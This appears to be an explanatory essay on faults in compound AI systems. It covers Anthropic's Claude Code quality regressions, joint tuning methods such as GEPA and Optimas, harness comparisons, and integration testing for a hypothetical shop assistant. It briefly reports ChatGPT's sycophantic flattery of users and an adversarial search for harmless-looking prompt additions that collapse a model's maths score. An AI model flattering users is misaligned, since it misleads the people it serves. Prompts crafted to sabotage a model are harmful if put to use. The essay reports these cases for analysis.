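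Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it acts. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that Claude Code appeared frozen. Anthropic's tests showed that medium effort made the model slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks, so the company made medium the default. Users could switch back, and Anthropic added several notices to remind them, but most stayed with the default. After more complaints, the company reversed the decision. It had known about the loss of quality from its tests, but the tests couldn't measure how much users would mind.

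**The caching bug.** Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so on each turn the model has the reasons for its previous edits. Anthropic also stores recently processed text in a cache to make the next request cheaper, and clears the cache after a period of inactivity. When a user returned after more than an hour, Claude Code would have to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic decided to shorten that first request by removing old reasoning once.

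A bug made Claude Code remove Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The deletions also stopped the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

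This change got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests (which check small pieces of code), end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so a ten-minute end-to-end test in a new session could never trigger it. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One, run only inside the company, concerned message queuing. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the version that customers had. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

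Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case, but they were ordinary for some users. According to devtake's *Anthropic admits three Claude Code bugs quietly tanked quality for six weeks*, the programmer Simon Willison had 11 sessions open when he read the company's account, and he spends more time working in stale sessions than in new ones. Anyone who left a long task open over lunch would also have had an idle session.

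Each new model behaves a little differently, so Anthropic retunes Claude Code's harness before every model release. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so when engineers began preparing the harness a few weeks before launch, they added a line to the system prompt. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. The engineers tested the change internally for weeks and found no loss on the evaluations they had chosen.

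After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and more ablations, removing lines from the prompt to measure what each contributed. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company had already noted that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems, so the limit may have cut text that the model was using to work things out. A drop on only one of several evaluations could be chance, though that is less likely because both models showed it. A test needs many tasks to detect a loss of this size reliably.

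### What kind of fault each one was

The length limit most closely matches the warning about local optimisation. Engineers succeeded in shortening the agent's output but unintentionally made it worse at coding. The limit also shows what can happen when a team fits a shared component to one model, because the line written for Opus 4.7 also reached Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

Anthropic says the line caused harm "in combination with other prompt changes", which suggests an interaction. The ablation it describes can't confirm this, because removing a line from the finished prompt measures the line's separate effect and any interaction together. To tell them apart, engineers would also have to test the line in the old prompt. In both this case and OpenAI's, the company's evidence supports a harmful side effect that it overlooked, but the interaction remains its interpretation.

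The effort setting doesn't support the warning in the same way, because Anthropic knew that it was giving up some quality for speed in the whole product and misjudged which its customers valued more. A company with one team and one global metric could make the same mistake by giving speed too much weight.

The caching fault was an ordinary programming error, not the result of one team sacrificing another's goal, and a correct version of the change would have done what Anthropic intended. It still bears on entanglement, because the error lay where Claude Code's handling of its history, Anthropic's interface for running the models and the reasoning feature meet. Anthropic later gave its automated reviewer the faulty change along with code from the other relevant repositories. The reviewer found the bug when running on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6. The reviewers of the original change may therefore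 have seen too little of the related code. However, because the later test used a change already known to be faulty, it doesn't show how many false alarms the automated reviewer would raise in daily use.

An earlier failure at Anthropic is a better example of parts that compensate for each other's faults. *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping infrastructure bugs that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. In one of them, engineers corrected an error in the code that selects the next token and removed a workaround from December 2024 that they thought was no longer needed. The workaround had also been hiding a separate fault in a fast approximate calculation. As with the shop's overly strict filter, a sensible local repair exposed a fault elsewhere, and the calculation sometimes gave completely wrong results.

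The company's evaluations missed the decline in 2025 partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. An agent that retries after an error can still finish the task, so a test that records only success or failure won't show the decline until it is severe.

### The remedies and whether they worked

Both companies tested the whole system, but OpenAI's tests didn't measure the behaviour that went wrong. Anthropic's tests measured too narrow a range of behaviour to catch one fault and didn't reproduce the conditions needed to reveal another. Most of the remedies the companies announced address these gaps.

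| Company | Gap | Announced remedy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No sycophancy test before release | Add one, and test more of the behaviour its guidelines describe |
| OpenAI | Good scores outweighed testers' doubts | Let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a release, even on qualitative evidence |
| OpenAI | Ratings reflected short-term approval | Give more weight to long-term satisfaction, improve A/B tests, and possibly let volunteers try a version early |
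| Anthropic | Staff and customers used different versions | Have more staff use the exact public version |
| Anthropic | Reviewers lacked related code | Give the automated reviewer more repositories |
| Anthropic | Too few evaluations of prompt changes | Run broad evaluations on each model for every prompt change, continue ablations, and restrict model-specific lines to their model |
| Anthropic | Losses of quality surfaced late | Observe risky changes for longer and release them gradually |

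Anthropic's list doesn't include a test that resumes a session after an hour idle. Having more staff use the public version would help, but the change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning had hidden the bug in most command-line sessions of that version too.

Later evidence on ChatGPT is encouraging but indirect. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared it with GPT-4o that October and found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in the technology newsletter Platformer, further changes cut responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65 to 80% compared with August. These results show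 that the model improved, but not whether the new release process would catch a different fault. The weakness in long conversations suggests that length was a problem for OpenAI as well as for Anthropic. Commercial pressure continued. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily use by 5% by the end of the year.

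After the bugs of 2025, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous quality checks on the systems its customers use. Seven months later, it again struggled to distinguish real complaints from ordinary variation. The 2026 faults were in the harness rather than the infrastructure, so the earlier measures may have worked where Anthropic applied them, but they did not protect the product as a whole.

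*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that the number of changes merged into Claude Code's code more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. Employees now try a change before customers do, and Anthropic releases it gradually, as it had promised. The lower share is real progress, but with twice as many changes, a 40% lower share still means about a fifth more reversals (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). The share also leaves out faults nobody has noticed yet. In the spring, the lower effort setting lasted 34 days before Anthropic reversed it, and the caching bug lasted 15.

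The Claude Code team has since put more emphasis on testing complete tasks. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) recommends end-to-end tests above all others because they are "difficult to fool", whereas unit tests can pass while the feature is broken. That is a good reason to prefer them, but the caching bug passed both unit and end-to-end tests.

Claude also writes about 90% of Claude Code and does most of the reviewing, so the reviewer may overlook the same things as the author. The developer paddo makes this criticism in *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), with some evidence from personal logs. A different model found a serious bug in 29 of 51 changes that Claude had already passed. These changes come from one developer's projects, and a second review by Claude might have found some of the same bugs. To learn how much using a different model helped, paddo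 would have to give both models the same 51 changes and compare what each found.

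## Can the parts be tuned for the whole instead?

OpenAI and Anthropic responded to these failures mainly by testing more. Developers can also address the cause, which is that teams tune each part to its own score. Some tune every part to the final answer's score. Others give each part a local score fitted to the final answer's score. A third group would remove most of the parts and rely on one strong model with as little around it as possible.

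### Adjusting prompts by the final score

Prompt optimisers get round the steps that ordinary training can't pass through. Lee and colleagues describe several ways of doing this in their survey.

DSPy, a programming library, runs the whole system on training questions and keeps the runs whose final answers score well. It then copies each step's input and output from those runs into that step's prompt as a worked example. If the system answers one of the shop's refund cases correctly, the search query from that case becomes an example in the query-writing prompt, although nobody judged the query itself. MIPRO, a later DSPy method, also varies the instructions. It estimates statistically which combinations of instructions and examples score well and uses this to choose what to try next.

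TextGrad uses written criticism. One language model compares the final answer with the expected one and describes what is wrong. Another works backwards through the system and writes suggestions for each step, and a third rewrites the prompts. Lee and colleagues note that errors can build up as imprecise criticism passes back through the steps, and that the number of model calls grows with the number of steps. They also note that the evidence for such methods is almost entirely experimental.

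*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) combines written criticism with an evolutionary search. In each round, GEPA takes one version of the system from a pool, chooses one of its prompts, and runs the system on a few tasks. A language model reads the full record of those runs, including error messages and graders' comments, and rewrites the prompt. If the whole system now scores higher on the same tasks, the new version joins the pool and GEPA scores it on a larger validation set.

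One of these rewrites shows what tuning for the whole can add. In a system that searches twice, the original prompt for the second search asked only for a query based on the question and a summary of the first results. GEPA expanded it into a page of advice, which warned against rephrasing the question and said to look for facts that the first search had probably missed. A team tuning the second search alone would have had little reason to add that advice.

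The scores below are averages over six tasks, including mathematics, fact-checking and questions that need several documents.

| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 45.23 | 53.03 |
| GRPO (reinforcement learning) | 48.91 | not tested |
| MIPROv2 | 47.84 | 58.67 |
| TextGrad | not tested | 59.14 |
| GEPA | 54.85 | 65.22 |
| GEPA with merging | 52.40 | 66.36 |

GRPO changes the model's weights instead of its prompts. It used 24,000 runs per task, while GEPA used fewer than 4,000 on average, but GRPO scored higher on competition mathematics, with 38% to GEPA's 32%.

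GEPA changes one prompt at a time, so it could get stuck at a component-wise optimum, where no single change helps. Agrawal and colleagues saw something like this when they always refined the version with the best average. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, that strategy gained 6.05 points, while GEPA gained 12.44 by also building on versions that were best at only some of the tasks. But a new version must still beat the one it came from on the small batch. The shop's whole pages and quoting prompt would probably fail that test, because each lowers the score without the other.

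Merging tries more directly to find good combinations, by taking one prompt from one line of versions and another from a second line. This helped GPT-4.1 Mini slightly, but on an instruction-following task it lowered Qwen3 8B's score from 38.61 to 28.23, below its starting score of 36.90. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the drop to when they merged prompts and how they divided the budget. A drop would also be expected if prompts improved in separate lines did not work well together.

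### Training several models together

*Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of parts that each work well but produce a poor result together. The researchers asked GPT-4 to have the image generator DALL-E draw three pictures of a cat getting angrier. GPT-4 wrote captions for a calm, a slightly irritated and a very angry cat, and DALL-E drew each caption accurately, but the three pictures did not clearly show the cat getting angrier.

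Their remedy extends direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains a model on pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Here the preference concerns the finished set of pictures. If $x$ is the request, $y$ the set of captions and $z_i$ the picture drawn from caption $y_i$, the probability of a complete run splits into one term for the language model and one for each picture:

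$$p(y, z \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\prod_{i=1}^{3} p(z_i \mid y_i)$$

A preference between two complete runs can therefore train both models, even though no error signal passes through the captions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tried this with Llama-3-8B and Stable Diffusion and measured how often the three pictures came out in the right order.

| | Image model untrained | Image model trained |
|---|---|---|
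| **Language model untrained** | 32% | 38% |
| **Language model trained** | 65% | 73% |

Training both models gave the best result, but the interaction effect is only 73 − 65 − 38 + 32 = +2 points, so nearly all of the gain equals the sum of the gains from training each model separately. The separate training runs already used the system's score, so sharing that measure seems to have mattered much more than changing both models at once. Drawing four sets with the untrained system and keeping the best one also raised the figure to 67%, though the score used to choose the set was closely related to the one used to evaluate it.

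A second experiment compared joint training with training each model separately on its own preferences. One small language model drafted an answer and another refined it. A GPT-4 judge preferred the system's answer to a reference answer 12.8% of the time before training, 16.6% after separate training and 19.8% after joint training. Training only the second model, using the system's score, gave 18.1%, more than training both separately. The test had 193 questions, though, so the 3.2-point advantage of joint over separate training amounts to about six answers.

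Training a retriever and a generator together is harder because each passage is either selected or not. A tiny change in a passage's score usually leaves the selection the same, so the error in the answer doesn't show how to adjust the retriever. *CLaRa* (He, Bai and colleagues, 2025) solves this by using the real selection to write the answer and a smoothed version, in which every passage has some weight, to calculate the adjustments. A compressor first turns each document into a short set of vectors, which then stay fixed so that the index does not go out of date during training. Training then adjusts both the part that represents the query and the part that writes the answer, using the error in predicting the answer's words.

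In one example, the question was how many yards the nephew of Ivory Lee Brown gained as a college freshman. The trained system's representation of the query contained traces of "NFL" and "Oklahoma". Neither word is in the question, but both help find the passage with the answer. A retriever trained only to match similar texts would have been less likely to add them.

Training parts together doesn't guarantee that they all improve. *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation* (2025) reports that an earlier joint method, VRAG, improved the retriever on two datasets but gave worse answers than the simpler method it was meant to replace. The paper's own method improved both the retriever and the answers. *Agentic-R* (2026) instead trains the parts in turn, keeping the retriever fixed while the search agent learns and then using the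 agent's new searches to train the retriever.

Zeng, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *CoSearch*, measured how much a search agent could gain from better ranking. Their agent, built on a 7-billion-parameter model, searches repeatedly and receives passages from a ranker. With a ranker trained only for relevance and then frozen, the agent's average F1 on seven sets of questions was 0.553. When they trained the agent and the ranker together, it rose to 0.568. When they moved every retrieved passage that contained the right answer to the top, it was 0.626. Joint training therefore closed about a fifth of the gap between the frozen ranker and this near-ideal ranking.

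When a passage containing the answer was available, Zeng and colleagues first rewarded the ranker for putting it near the top, and added the final-answer score only once the ranking was good enough. They did not train the ranker on the final answer alone because an agent that reasons badly can get the answer wrong even with a good ranking, and when there are several searches it's unclear which one deserves the credit.

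### Giving each part a score that tracks the whole

A local score solves the problem of credit if raising it also improves the result of the whole system. *OASES* (2026) uses the final answer to derive such a score for search agents. It estimates how good an answer the agent could give after each search and rewards that search for any improvement in the estimate.

Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *OPTIMAS*, built a more general method for systems with several kinds of component. It works as follows:

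1. Run the system as far as one component and sample two different outputs from it.
2. Run the rest of the system on each output, several times if the results vary, and compare the average final scores.
3. Train a reward model to give the higher local score to the output that led to the better result.
4. Choose a component at random and tune it to raise its local score. For a prompt this means trying new wordings, for a small model reinforcement learning, and for a numerical setting trying other values.
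5. Run the whole system on held-out examples and keep the change only if the final score rises.
6. After an accepted change, collect new pairs of outputs and update the reward models.

Suppose the shop's retriever can return either three passages that repeat the same refund rule or a mixed set that includes the deadline. Optimas would run the language model, the refund tool and the filter on both sets. If the mixed set leads to correct outcomes more often, it receives the higher local score, regardless of its NDCG.

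The goal is close to the condition for safe local tuning. For component $k$ with input $x_k$ and possible outputs $y_k^+$ and $y_k^-$, the local reward $r_k$ and the final score $R$ should satisfy

$$r_k(x_k, y_k^+) \geq r_k(x_k, y_k^-) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}[R \mid y_k^+] \geq \mathbb{E}[R \mid y_k^-]$$

The averages on the right depend on the current versions of the later components. The original condition was much stronger because it had to hold for every version. Optimas requires only the weaker condition, which makes step 6 necessary, since a reward fitted to one language model may be wrong for the next.

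Wu, Sarthi and colleagues tested Optimas on five systems and gave the main methods a similar number of full runs. The scores use different measures, but higher is always better.

| Task | Test examples | Untuned | TextGrad | DSPy | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation | 99 | 21.21 | 20.88 | 18.18 | 24.24 |
| Medical questions | 500 | 57.46 | 56.96 | 60.26 | 69.13 |
| Biomedical search | 96 | 40.73 | 41.31 | 41.40 | 50.54 |
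| HotpotQA (multi-document questions) | 100 | 33.80 | 24.86 | 44.90 | 50.48 |
| Code generation | 70 | 36.67 | 35.71 | 33.81 | 38.92 |

Only Optimas improved all five systems. DSPy raised the HotpotQA score by 11 points but lowered the product recommendation score by 3, and TextGrad lowered four of the five scores. So tuning a system by its final score can still lower that score on new examples.

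Wu, Sarthi and colleagues report an average gain of 11.92% over the best baseline, but for two tasks they did not compare Optimas with the highest-scoring alternative. On product recommendation, that was a reinforcement learning method, which scored 21.89. On code, it was the untuned system. With those scores as the baselines, the average gain falls to about 10.6%.

The comparison with DSPy also needs care. Its loss on product recommendation is three out of 99 examples, or about 3 points, which is smaller than the ±3.78-point spread in the untuned system's score. DSPy could adjust only the last of that system's three components, while Optimas also trained the two small models before it. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues had also switched off DSPy's worked examples, which are central to how it normally works. The larger gains on medical questions and biomedical search are better evidence for Optimas,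 though on medical questions a method that only chose which model to use for each step came close, scoring 67.93.

The most useful result may be a test of the local scores. Given two outputs of the same component, the learned rewards gave a higher score to the one with the better expected result 77.96% of the time. GPT-4o, after seeing 20 examples, chose correctly 49.52% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4o is an old model and a current one might do better, but the result suggests that a reviewer may learn little about a component's effect by reading its output. The learned rewards did that well only because they came from running the rest of the system, and they still ranked more than one pair in five wrongly.

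Optimas is mathematically guaranteed to end at a component-wise optimum if the rewards are accurate and each component always has a unique best setting. At such a point, no change to a single component improves the result, but changing several together still might. Even with Optimas, the shop could therefore miss the gain from combining the whole pages with the quoting prompt. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues point out that this limit applies to one-at-a-time optimisation in general.

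Step 5 shows that they did not trust the local rewards to replace a test of the whole. Their check used only 20 held-out examples. One lucky success among 20 raises the score by five points, so a useless change could easily pass if the system gets about a quarter of its cases right. In a smaller HotpotQA experiment, the final F1 was 0.28 with three candidate prompts per step, 0.19 with five, 0.30 with seven and 0.24 with ten. The lack of a pattern suggests that chance strongly influenced the final result.

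### Relying on one strong model

Both approaches so far keep the assembly, but *Harness as a Language* (2026) argues for getting rid of most of it. In its experiments, a simple agent could develop memory and a way of improving itself from prompting alone, if it could write code, refer to parts of its own context and start subagents (helper agents for part of a task). The paper suggests training a model in such a minimal harness and letting it learn to build its own tools and workflows. One training process would then shape what separate teams now design by hand. The idea draws on the "bitter lesson", the view that general learning methods eventually beat structure that people build in.

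The single-model results in the Optimas paper provide little evidence about this. One model alone scored 35.47 on code, close to the assembled system's 36.67, but zero on biomedical search. The experiments used models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which are now far behind current models.

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with ten models of increasing strength. It compared mini-SWE-agent, which gives a model little more than a command line, with OpenCode, a full product with many components. On 300 bug-fixing tasks, OpenCode's advantage shrank from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.67 with the newer Qwen3.7-Max. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the scores were 34.3% and 33.7%, a difference of about two tasks.

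The pattern reversed on the harder task of writing a whole program from scratch, where only the newest models consistently did better with OpenCode and weaker ones couldn't make use of it. Bug-fixing benchmarks are older, and developers may have trained their models on similar tasks, so familiarity could explain part of the shrinking advantage. Hu and colleagues also ran every model without extended reasoning, which makes it harder to say what current reasoning models need.

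Hu and colleagues then added components to the simple harness one at a time. For Qwen3.7-Max, file tools gained 4.57 points and subagents designed for the task gained 5.91, but compressing the conversation history lost 4.86. All the components together, including compression, gained 7.37 points, less than the sum of the two best. They tested the components only individually and all together, so their results don't show whether the full version would have done better without compression.

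Stronger models have not made the choice of harness unimportant. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested five models in four harnesses on three sets of tasks. These are the shares of 63 difficult command-line tasks that two of the models completed:

| | OpenHands | PI |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5** | 57.1% | 30.2% |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 49.2% | 60.3% |

The interaction effect is about 38 points. A team that uses Claude Opus 5 with OpenHands would lose 27 points by changing only the harness and 8 by changing only the model, but would gain 3 by changing both. No other single change of model or harness in the study would have helped either, so this pairing is a component-wise optimum. The 3-point gain is only two tasks and could be chance, but the 27-point loss is 17 tasks.

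PI is the leaner harness, so GPT-6 Astra's results fit the argument for minimal structure and Claude Opus 5's do not. One possible reason, based on the run records, is that PI sets no default time limit on commands. In PI, 34 runs hung on a final command that never returned, but GPT-6 Astra set its own limits on most commands. OpenHands has a different weakness, since it stops an agent that repeats the same failed action. This ended 55 runs, including 48 in which Kimi K3 kept making the same malformed edit. Such details are small and easy to change, so much of a harness's value may come from a few safeguards that suit the model rather than from elaborate structure.

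Buying the model and the harness from the same company doesn't guarantee the best results. Claude Opus 5 did best in Anthropic's Claude Code on two of the three sets of tasks, but GPT-6 Astra never did best in OpenAI's Codex. *It's Not the Capability* (2026) found that stronger models don't always need a lighter harness. Over 432 runs, the leading chat model did better with a light harness and the leading reasoning model with a strict one. Because the study tested only one model of each kind, it can't establish a new rule about which models need which harness. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a survey, also concludes that no fixed harness is best for every model.

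A stronger model could simplify the shop's assistant. It might need fewer instructions, write its own search queries and pick out the relevant passages. But it would still need a retriever to find the shop's current refund rules and a tool to pay refunds. The shop would still have to check that these parts work together, though there would be fewer of them.

### Access, ownership and cost

Joint training usually requires access to the models' weights. Wang, Zhang and colleagues began with GPT-4 and DALL-E but had to run their experiments on open models. *CLaRa* and *CoSearch* also train models directly. The shop could train its fine-tuned language model this way, but not the retriever it licensed from a vendor. The vendor has other customers, and a ranking that suits the shop's prompt may not suit theirs.

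Prompt optimisers only need to run the system, so they work with closed models. Optimas can also tune whatever settings a vendor exposes. In its HotpotQA system, it adjusted how many passages the retriever returned without changing the retriever. The shop could do the same, but if the vendor's ranking is the problem, better settings and prompts can only work around it.

Ownership within a company can also be an obstacle. To tune the shop's assistant as a whole, someone needs permission to change all four teams' components and authority to reject a change even if it raises one team's score. Conway remarked that design groups rarely compromise for one another, so that permission and authority may be harder to get than the software.

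Complete runs can also be expensive. GEPA's budget with Qwen3 8B averaged 3,936 runs per task, most of which it used to compare candidates rather than to learn. A run of the shop's assistant might cost a few cents, but long agent tasks cost much more. On the difficult command-line tasks, GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in a third harness, DeepSeek Harness, so 3,936 runs would cost about $18,000 or $78,000. Optimas reduces the number of full runs by learning local rewards, and needed about 310 for product recommendation, but it has to run part of the system many times to learn them.

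A new model may also require repeating the tuning, as when Anthropic retunes Claude Code before each model release. Some of the earlier tuning can carry over. Prompts that GEPA tuned for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.00 points, more than TextGrad and MIPROv2 gained by tuning for GPT-4.1 Mini directly. GEPA gained 12.19 points when it tuned prompts for GPT-4.1 Mini itself, so reusing the Qwen3 8B prompts would have lost about a quarter of the benefit.

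### When the final score is wrong

All of these methods rely on the final score to measure what people want. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues found that one of their learned rewards for HotpotQA gave higher scores to short answers. The prompt they tuned with it explicitly limited the answer's length. They trace this to the final score, F1, which measures word overlap.

Suppose the reference answer to a customer's question is "14 days". A reply of exactly those words has an F1 of 1. "You have 14 days from delivery to claim" contains both reference words among eight, so its precision is 0.25, its recall is 1, and

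$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.25 \times 1}{0.25 + 1} = 0.4$$

The longer reply is more useful to a customer but scores less than half as much. The local reward correctly reflected the final score, which was higher for shorter answers, so aligning the two more closely would only have made the answers shorter. Some of Optimas's gain on HotpotQA may therefore come from shorter answers rather than more correct ones. ChatGPT's flattery had a similar cause, since users rated the whole reply and their ratings still rewarded the wrong thing.

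Agrawal and colleagues showed how much a prompt can change a score. They ran GEPA in reverse to search for harmless-looking additions that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics. Adding trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to the instructions cut its score from 76% to 10%. Most replies ended with the placeholder text from the formatting instruction instead of an answer. The combination of the trivia and a strict formatting rule caused the drop, so the new score was a poor measure of the model's mathematical ability.

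A good measure can also mislead if an agent is tuned on too few tasks. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, used three methods to tune an agent on difficult command-line tasks and then added new tasks. One method, GEPA, had raised the pass rate on the original tasks from 62.5% to 70.8%. On the expanded set, the GEPA-tuned agent passed 54.5%, against 56.8% for the untuned agent. The percentages suggest a difference of one attempt out of 44, which is too small to show that tuning did harm, but the earlier gain had vanished. The prompt had grown from 5 lines to 103, organised as lessons about particular tasks.

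The method that did best scored 72.7% on the expanded set before any further tuning. It rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already do. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi work for RELAI, the company that developed the method, and the set of tasks was small. Such a rule also protects only what the tasks measure. If the shop counts cases that end with the right decision, the right sum and nothing harmful in the reply, an optimiser could remove the explanation of why a claim failed without lowering the score or triggering the rule.

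## What should an integration test of such a system contain?

The shop uses its tests to decide which changes reach customers, however it tunes its assistant. Software engineers worked out how to test assembled systems long before language models existed. Most of their methods still help, but some fail when one of the parts is a model.

### The classical orders of testing

*Integration and Component-based Software Testing*, a set of university course slides by Anderson, Pezzè and Young, compares the usual orders in which engineers join and test parts. Until every part is ready, engineers use stand-ins. A driver sends requests to the part under test, and a stub answers the requests that part sends to others.

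- **Bottom-up.** The shop would start with components that need no others, such as the refund tool, and use drivers to send them made-up requests. It would find payment faults early but see no customer conversation until late.
- **Top-down.** The shop would start with the chat window and the code that runs the conversation, while stubs return fixed passages and pretend to pay refunds. It would see conversations early but real search results late.
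- **Sandwich.** The shop would work from both ends towards the middle, which takes fewer stand-ins. It could also complete one feature at a time, such as refunds for broken goods, across all the components involved.
- **All at once.** The shop would connect everything and then test it. Anderson and colleagues call this "extreme and desperate", because when something goes wrong, any part could be responsible.

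They also suggest starting with the riskiest modules, to find problems early. For the shop, that means the language model and the refund tool, which together can send money to the wrong person.

Some faults can't be seen by examining any one part alone. Two modules may use different units for the same quantity. In one version of the Apache web server, a module failed to release memory that belonged to a structure created elsewhere in the program. The module's own code contained no obvious error, and testing it alone would almost never have exposed the leak.

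### What a language model changes

A conventional test gives a part a fixed input and compares the output with the right one. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) explains that an agent may give a different reply each time, and that several replies may be equally acceptable. A test can pass on one run and fail on the next although nobody has changed anything. The test therefore needs a required success rate over many runs and a way to recognise a good reply that differs from any seen before.

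*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that engineers at BMW and Amazon Web Services use for a drivers' assistant. In one test, a stub, which is a scripted stand-in for the language model, plays the start of a conversation. The real model then takes over, a customer asks for winter tyres, and the test checks the record of tool calls for the right appointment. Scripting the start is fast and cheap, and it puts the real model in the situation the engineers want to test.

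But Kohl and colleagues warn that replacing every interacting component with a stand-in reveals little about integration. A scripted model that always requests a £30 refund can show that the shop's tool pays £30, but not whether the real model would request £30 after reading a distracting page about furniture. A stub for the retriever that always returns the right rule would hide the same fault, because the model would never receive the distracting page.

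Developers don't agree on what an integration test is. The documentation of LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, uses the term only for tests that make real network calls. Under the definition Kohl and colleagues use, a team could pass all its integration tests without calling its model.

### What developers test now

*An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications. Tools, workflows and other predictable parts received more than 70% of the testing effort. The part in which the model plans received less than 5%, and prompts appeared in about 1% of tests. The study covers unit tests in public code, so it would miss prompt evaluations that a company runs separately.

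Even the ordinary code around the model often goes untested. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined the code in ten popular agents that depends on what the model writes, such as the lines that read a tool request. The agents' own tests ran 44% of those lines on average, and they caught 34% of the small faults that the researchers planted there. Coverage ranged from 5% of lines for RD-Agent to 93% for Kimi Code, so such thin testing is avoidable.

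Safety and reliability also get little attention. Huo and colleagues report that only 7 to 8% of tests in open-source agent projects cover security, speed, recovery from faults and similar requirements. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and Shin, 2026) reviewed 157 agent projects and found only partial protection against high-risk actions.

### Five layers for the shop

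A test plan for the customer-service assistant could have five layers.

| Layer | What it can catch | What it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| Component tests | A tool that pays the wrong sum, or a retriever that misses half the rules | Faults that depend on neighbouring components |
| Interface tests | Mismatched versions, units, formats and permissions | Assumptions that nobody has written down |
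| Paired swaps | Two changes that help alone but do harm together, or the reverse | Interactions among three or more changes, and very small ones |
| End-to-end tasks | Wrong decisions, duplicate payments, harmful replies | Situations that nobody thought to include |
| Staged release | Problems that arise only with real customers | Rare or slow harm, and harm that customers enjoy |

**Component tests** are cheap enough to run after every change, and they keep broken parts out of the more expensive layers. In the process that Kohl and colleagues recommend, a new version reaches the next layer only after passing every test in the current one. This rule is sensible for definite defects, such as a refund of the wrong amount, but applying it to local metrics would build local tuning into the release process. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, the pruning method that gave the best answers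 also had the worst ranking score, so a rule that rejected any fall in NDCG would have blocked it. The shop should block changes that introduce defects, but treat a lower local score as a reason to look more closely.

**Interface tests** check whether each component's neighbours behave as its makers assumed. The first step is to write these assumptions down, which the makers of the packages at Carnegie Mellon did not do.

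| Connection | Assumption | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding model and search index | The same embedding model produced both | Compare version labels, then search for passages with known positions |
| Retriever and language model | Passages are current and complete | Check their dates, and look for rules cut in half |
| Language model and refund tool | Amounts are in pounds, and the order belongs to this customer | Send 30, 3000, "thirty" and another customer's order number |
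| Language model and safety filter | The filter recognises this model's harmful replies | Run the filter on harmful replies from the current model |

A scripted stand-in for the model is the right tool for the refund row, because that row tests how the connecting code handles bad requests, and a good model might produce too few of them.

Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, describe an error caused by splitting a document in the wrong place. The document stated that a company had introduced an online booking platform, but the program that splits documents into passages put that sentence outside the passage about the platform's success. The retriever found the right document, but the model replied that the platform was "not specified", which would have seemed reasonable to anyone testing only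 the model.

Writing assumptions down also helps to automate the tests. Xiong and colleagues built a test generator that works from descriptions of the data each part requires, what must be true before it runs, and the order in which parts interact. Its tests detected 43 of 250 past bugs, while the best existing generator detected two. They also exposed 122 bugs in the latest versions of the agents, and developers had confirmed 69 of these by the time the paper appeared. Because the tests missed about five in six past bugs, the shop needs other layers of tests as well.

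### Swapping two parts at a time

To test for an interaction effect directly, the shop needs to score the assistant in four configurations: with neither change, with each change alone, and with both. It can then calculate the effect from the four scores, as in the example of whole policy pages and the prompt that asks for the relevant clause.

1. Freeze everything else, including the model version, the shop's rules and the test customers' orders.
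2. Run the same tasks in all four configurations. Mix the order of the runs, so that if a provider changes its model partway through, the change affects all four alike.
3. Compare the average scores, and list the tasks that fail only when both changes are present.
4. Repeat those tasks many times in all four configurations, because a single failure could be chance.

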